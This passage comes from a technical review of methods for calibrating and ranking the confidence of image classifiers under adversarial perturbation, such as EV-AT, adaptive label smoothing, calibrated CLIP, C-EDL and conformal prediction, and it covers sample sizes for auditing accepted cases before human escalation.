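Suppose the model has an average confidence of 0.90 on the most fragile group but is right only 80% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the label value for that group falls from 1 to 0.99 and keeps falling after each pass until confidence matches accuracy. Class-adjusted mixup applies the same kind of feedback to each class.

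The table shows expected calibration error (ECE) on CIFAR-100, where accuracy hardly differed between methods. One version of the method measures fragility once, on an ordinary model, while the other repeats the attacks during training and so takes more compute.

| Method | Unaltered images | Damaged images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6.1% | 18.2% |
| Label smoothing | 2.8% | 16.3% |
| Temperature scaling | 4.3% | 14.0% |
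| Adaptive smoothing, cheaper | 2.6% | 14.2% |
| Adaptive smoothing, costlier | 2.3% | 13.2% |

On damaged images, the lower-compute version did no better than temperature scaling. The results were better on damaged CIFAR-10 images, where ECE fell from 16.7% to 6.4%, about the same as for an ensemble of five ordinary networks.

Softened labels again conflicted with ensembling when five adaptively smoothed networks were averaged. On damaged ImageNet photographs, the ensemble's ECE was 5.1%, worse than the 4.2% for an ensemble of five ordinary networks. Qin and colleagues reduced the smoothed ensemble's ECE to 4.0% by adjusting the labels according to the confidence of the whole ensemble.

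Adaptive smoothing improves calibration but doesn't make a model robust, because it uses attacks only to sort the images and never trains the model on altered ones. Its effect on error detection is unknown. It should harm ranking less than uniform label smoothing does, since it softens labels mainly where errors are common. One test by Qin and colleagues offers some support for this. When they mixed CIFAR-10 images with unfamiliar ones from CIFAR-100, the model's uncertainty separated the two with an AUROC of 0.885 under adaptive smoothing, compared with 0.832 under uniform smoothing.

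### Aligning evidence: EV-AT

Sournac and colleagues designed their own method, evidential adversarial training (EV-AT), after finding that several robust models ranked their errors badly. The network outputs an amount of evidence $e_k \ge 0$ for each label. Adding 1 gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of probabilities:

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}.$$

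The model predicts the class with the largest $p_k$, and $S$ measures the total evidence. Parameters of (6, 3, 3) and (60, 30, 30) give the same probabilities of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, but the second set represents ten times as much evidence.

The training objective has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{EV}}(\alpha, y) + \beta\,D\big(\log\alpha,\ \log\alpha'\big),$$

where $\alpha$ comes from the unaltered image and $\alpha'$ from the attacked one. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{EV}}$ rewards a correct answer on the unaltered image and adds a penalty for evidence that supports wrong labels. The second part, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes any difference $D$ between the two sets of parameters. The attack used in training tries to make this difference as large as possible.

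Changes in a logarithm correspond to proportional changes. If no logarithm moves by more than $\rho$, every probability stays within a factor of $e^{2\rho}$ of its old value. With $\rho = 0.05$, an attacker could move a confidence of 0.60 only to between 0.54 and 0.66, so the case would still fall below a threshold of 0.80 and be escalated. Training lowers $\rho$ but doesn't guarantee any particular value.

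The next table compares EV-AT with two earlier methods on CIFAR-10, using the large network and basic augmentation. Accepted errors and the share escalated are averages over all thresholds.

| | Standard | IKL-AT | EV-AT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 85.1% | 85.0% | 88.2% |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 51.6% | 56.2% | 55.4% |
| Errors escalated, clean | 81.3% | 76.7% | 81.4% |
| Errors escalated, AutoAttack | 74.5% | 74.3% | 76.0% |
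| Accepted errors per 1,000, clean | 28 | 35 | 22 |
| Accepted errors per 1,000, AutoAttack | 123 | 113 | 107 |

On clean images, EV-AT escalates the same share of its errors as standard adversarial training, but it lets fewer through because it makes fewer. Unlike IKL-AT, it gains robustness without getting worse at ranking which predictions are likely to be wrong. Averaged over clean and attacked images and all four kinds of augmentation, its AUGRC was 6.5%, compared with 7.7% for the best earlier method. It also beat IKL-AT under PGD and when the attack limit applied to the overall size of the change to the image.

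### Which parts of EV-AT matter?

Sournac and colleagues removed or replaced one part at a time, using AugMix. The figures are averages over clean and attacked images.

| Version | Accuracy | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 71.5% | 6.7% |
| Ordinary attack during training | 71.3% | 6.4% |
| Ordinary log loss on clean images | 69.6% | 7.9% |
| No weight perturbation | 68.5% | 8.2% |
| Aligning $\alpha$ instead of $\log\alpha$ | 67.3% | 10.3% |
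| Aligning the probabilities | 64.6% | 10.4% |
| No alignment ($\beta = 0$) | 20.1% | 37.7% |

The special attack on the evidence seems unnecessary, because an ordinary attack led to slightly fewer accepted errors. EV-AT relies heavily on weight perturbation, a technique from earlier work. Without it, EV-AT's AUGRC is 8.2%, no better than the 7.9% that standard adversarial training reached with the same augmentation.

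The last row can't be used to judge how much alignment adds to a working model, because training without alignment evidently failed altogether. An average accuracy of 20.1% means that the model got at most about 40% of clean images right, whereas a network trained only on clean CIFAR-10 images normally gets more than 90%.

### Is the evidence real?

Evidential models have a known theoretical weakness. For one labelled image, the main term of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{EV}}$ works out as

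$$-\log\int \pi_y\,\text{Dir}(\pi\mid\alpha)\,d\pi = -\log\frac{\alpha_y}{S},$$

which is the ordinary log loss on the model's probabilities. Parameters of (7, 3) and (70, 30) give exactly the same loss on any label. The labels can therefore teach the model that the probability is 0.7, but not how much evidence it should claim for that number. The total depends on the penalty term and on the network.

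Sournac and colleagues acknowledge this criticism, citing proofs that no loss rewards an honest distribution over probabilities in the way that log loss rewards honest probabilities. They reply that evidential scores often rank cases well in practice. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) examines the same criticism and tests several evidential methods on unfamiliar and damaged images.

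The criticism matters less for EV-AT because its escalation score is the entropy of the probabilities $p_k$, which doesn't use $S$ directly. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) raises a more practical concern. It reports that adversarial training of evidential models is sensitive to the strength of the penalty on wrong evidence and can become ineffective, so a developer who moves EV-AT to a new task may have to tune that penalty again. Sournac and colleagues tested only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and name larger datasets and networks as the next step.

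### When an attack makes the model more certain

CLIP is a widely used model that classifies an image by comparing it with short text descriptions, such as "a photo of a dog", so it needs no training examples of the classes. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) attacked CLIP on 16 datasets by changing pixel values by at most 1 on the 0 to 255 scale. Accuracy collapsed, and on most of the datasets the model's uncertainty also fell. A system that escalates uncertain cases could therefore send fewer of them to humans while nearly every answer was wrong.

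Their remedy fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder on attacked images. They turn the similarity between an image and each description into a Dirichlet parameter, then minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ce}} + \lambda\,\text{KL}\big(\text{Dir}(\alpha')\,\|\,\text{Dir}(\alpha)\big).$$

The first term is the usual loss on the attacked image. The second term grows when the attacked image's distribution differs from the clean image's, especially where it assigns probability to something that the clean image's evidence rules out.

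The direction of this comparison was crucial. With the first term alone, average accuracy was 43.8% on unaltered images and 28.7% under AutoAttack. Adding the second term raised these to 54.2% and 30.6%, but swapping $\alpha$ and $\alpha'$ lowered them to 36.7% and 24.4%. Comparing ordinary probabilities instead of Dirichlet distributions made little difference in either direction.

Lu and colleagues also report that, under a stronger attack, their method had lower calibration error than earlier robust versions of CLIP and its uncertainty scores detected errors better. But average accuracy under that attack was only about 21%, so even with a perfect ranking, nearly four in five images would have to go to a person to catch every error.

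The fine-tuned model is also about ten points less accurate than the original CLIP on unaltered images, and it does poorly on specialised ones. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, clean accuracy fell from 42.7% to 19.3%, and accuracy under AutoAttack was 2.3%, compared with 11.4% for the simplest earlier method. Lu and colleagues suggest that CLIP understands such images badly to begin with, so training the model to keep its clean output under attack preserves little of value. An operator with medical or satellite images shouldn't expect the benefits seen on everyday photographs.

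### Checking several views of the same input

C-EDL leaves the trained model alone and changes the score. Barker, Bethell and Gerasimou (2025), in *Quantifying Adversarial Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning using Conflict Resolution*, start from an existing evidential model and run it on several slightly transformed copies of each input. The transformations shouldn't change the right answer, so disagreement between the copies is a warning sign. One of their two measures of conflict is the average relative spread of the evidence,

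$$C_{\text{intra}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\text{standard deviation of }\alpha_k}{\text{mean of }\alpha_k},$$

taken over the copies. The other rises when a single copy gives strong support to two labels at once. When conflict is high, C-EDL reduces the total evidence, and the case becomes more likely to fall on the human side of the threshold.

Running the model on several transformed copies of each input can repair the confidence ranking, because it adds new information about each case. Barker and colleagues report that, in their tests, the share of attacked inputs the system accepted fell by up to about 90%, and the share of unfamiliar inputs by up to about 55%, with little change on ordinary inputs. The method multiplies the computation by the number of copies, and it can't catch an error the model makes on every copy. An attacker who knew the transformations could look for a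 change that fools the model on all of them.

### Refitting on current data

With recent labelled cases, an operator can repair calibration or a misplaced threshold, but not bad ranking. Reviewers produce labels every day, but only for escalated cases. These can show that a threshold is too high, but they are much weaker evidence that it is too low. Suppose the threshold is 0.90 and reviewers find that the model was right on 97% of the cases between 0.80 and 0.90. The operator then has good reason to lower the threshold. If the model was right on only 70% of them, its answers above 0.90 may have become worse too, but the reviewers haven't seen any of those.

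An operator who expects attacks must also include attacked inputs in the held-out data. These inputs should come from attacks that continue after the model's answer changes.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a way to choose a threshold with a mathematical guarantee. The system returns a set of labels instead of one, containing every label whose score reaches a cut-off $q$:

$$\Gamma(x) = \{k : f_k(x) \ge q\}.$$

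To find $q$, the developer takes $n$ labelled held-out cases and notes the score that the model gave to the correct label in each. If the set may miss the correct label in a share $r$ of cases, $q$ is the $\lceil (n+1)(1-r)\rceil$-th largest of these scores. With 999 cases and $r = 0.1$, that is the 900th largest. The guarantee is then

$$P\big(y \in \Gamma(x)\big) \ge 1-r.$$

It holds for any model, even a badly calibrated one. A natural escalation rule is to accept an answer when the set contains exactly one label. If $q$ is 0.15, an image with 0.90 for "cat" and 0.10 for "dog" gets the set {cat}, and the system answers. An image with 0.70 for "cat" and 0.30 for "dog" gets {cat, dog} and goes to a person.

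But the guarantee limits the miss rate only over all cases together, not among the accepted ones. Suppose 600 of 1,000 cases get a single label and are accepted, and the sets miss the correct label 100 times, as $r = 0.1$ allows. All 100 misses could be among the 600, which would make the selective risk 16.7%. How many are depends on the ranking, which conformal prediction doesn't improve.

The guarantee also requires the held-out and new cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. A new scanner breaks this assumption, and so does an attacker who alters only the new cases. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (Bao, Dang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the guarantee still holds if an attack affects both groups in the same way. Some methods the paper reviews keep a guarantee against every change within a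 fixed limit, but they enlarge the sets to do it, so more cases would go to people.

Bao and colleagues combine conformal prediction with adversarial training. Their attack tries to maximize

$$\sum_k \sigma\!\left(\frac{f_k(x') - f_y(x')}{T}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ turns each difference into a number between 0 and 1. For a small $T$, this roughly counts the labels that score at least as high as the correct one. Training on the attacked images then rewards sets that contain the correct label and few others.

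With a target of 90%, the sets on attacked CIFAR-10 images held 3.1 labels on average, compared with 4.0 for TRADES. On CIFAR-100 the sets were almost the same size, at 32.1 labels compared with 32.3, and under Square Attack TRADES had the smaller sets. The researchers attacked the held-out images as well as the new ones, which preserves the guarantee. The results therefore show that training can make the sets more useful under a known attack. An operator who chose the cut-off on clean images would not have this guarantee.

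### Auditing the accepted cases

A direct way to find errors among the cases a model accepted is to have people check a random sample of them. This requires no assumption about what has changed. The check doesn't fix anything by itself, but it shows whether the escalation threshold is misplaced and provides the missing labels needed to choose a new one.

Suppose an operator set the threshold for a selective risk of 2% and wants to know how many cases to check to detect a rise to 4%. In 500 checked cases, the operator should expect about 10 errors at the old rate and 20 at the new one. If the operator raises the alarm at 16 or more errors, there is about a 5% chance of a false alarm when the risk is still 2%, and about an 85% chance of detecting the rise when it is 4%. Under the binomial distribution, other sample sizes compare as follows.

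| Accepted cases checked | Errors that raise the alarm | False alarm at 2% | Alarm at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 5% | 37% |
| 250 | 10 | 3% | 54% |
| 500 | 16 | 5% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 29 | 3% | 97% |

A sample of 100 would miss a doubling of the error rate more often than not. If a system accepts 1,000 cases a day and reviewers audit 25 of them, collecting a sample of 500 takes 20 days. By then the higher error rate will have produced roughly 400 extra errors. Smaller changes take much longer to detect, because the required sample size grows with the inverse square of the difference.

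Audits are poorly suited to catching rare, deliberate attacks. Suppose an attacker gets 10 errors past the threshold among 8,000 accepted cases. A random audit of 500 cases has only a 48% chance of including at least one of them, and one more error would not stand out from the usual ten. Against such an attacker, the operator depends on how well the model and its confidence score withstand the attack.
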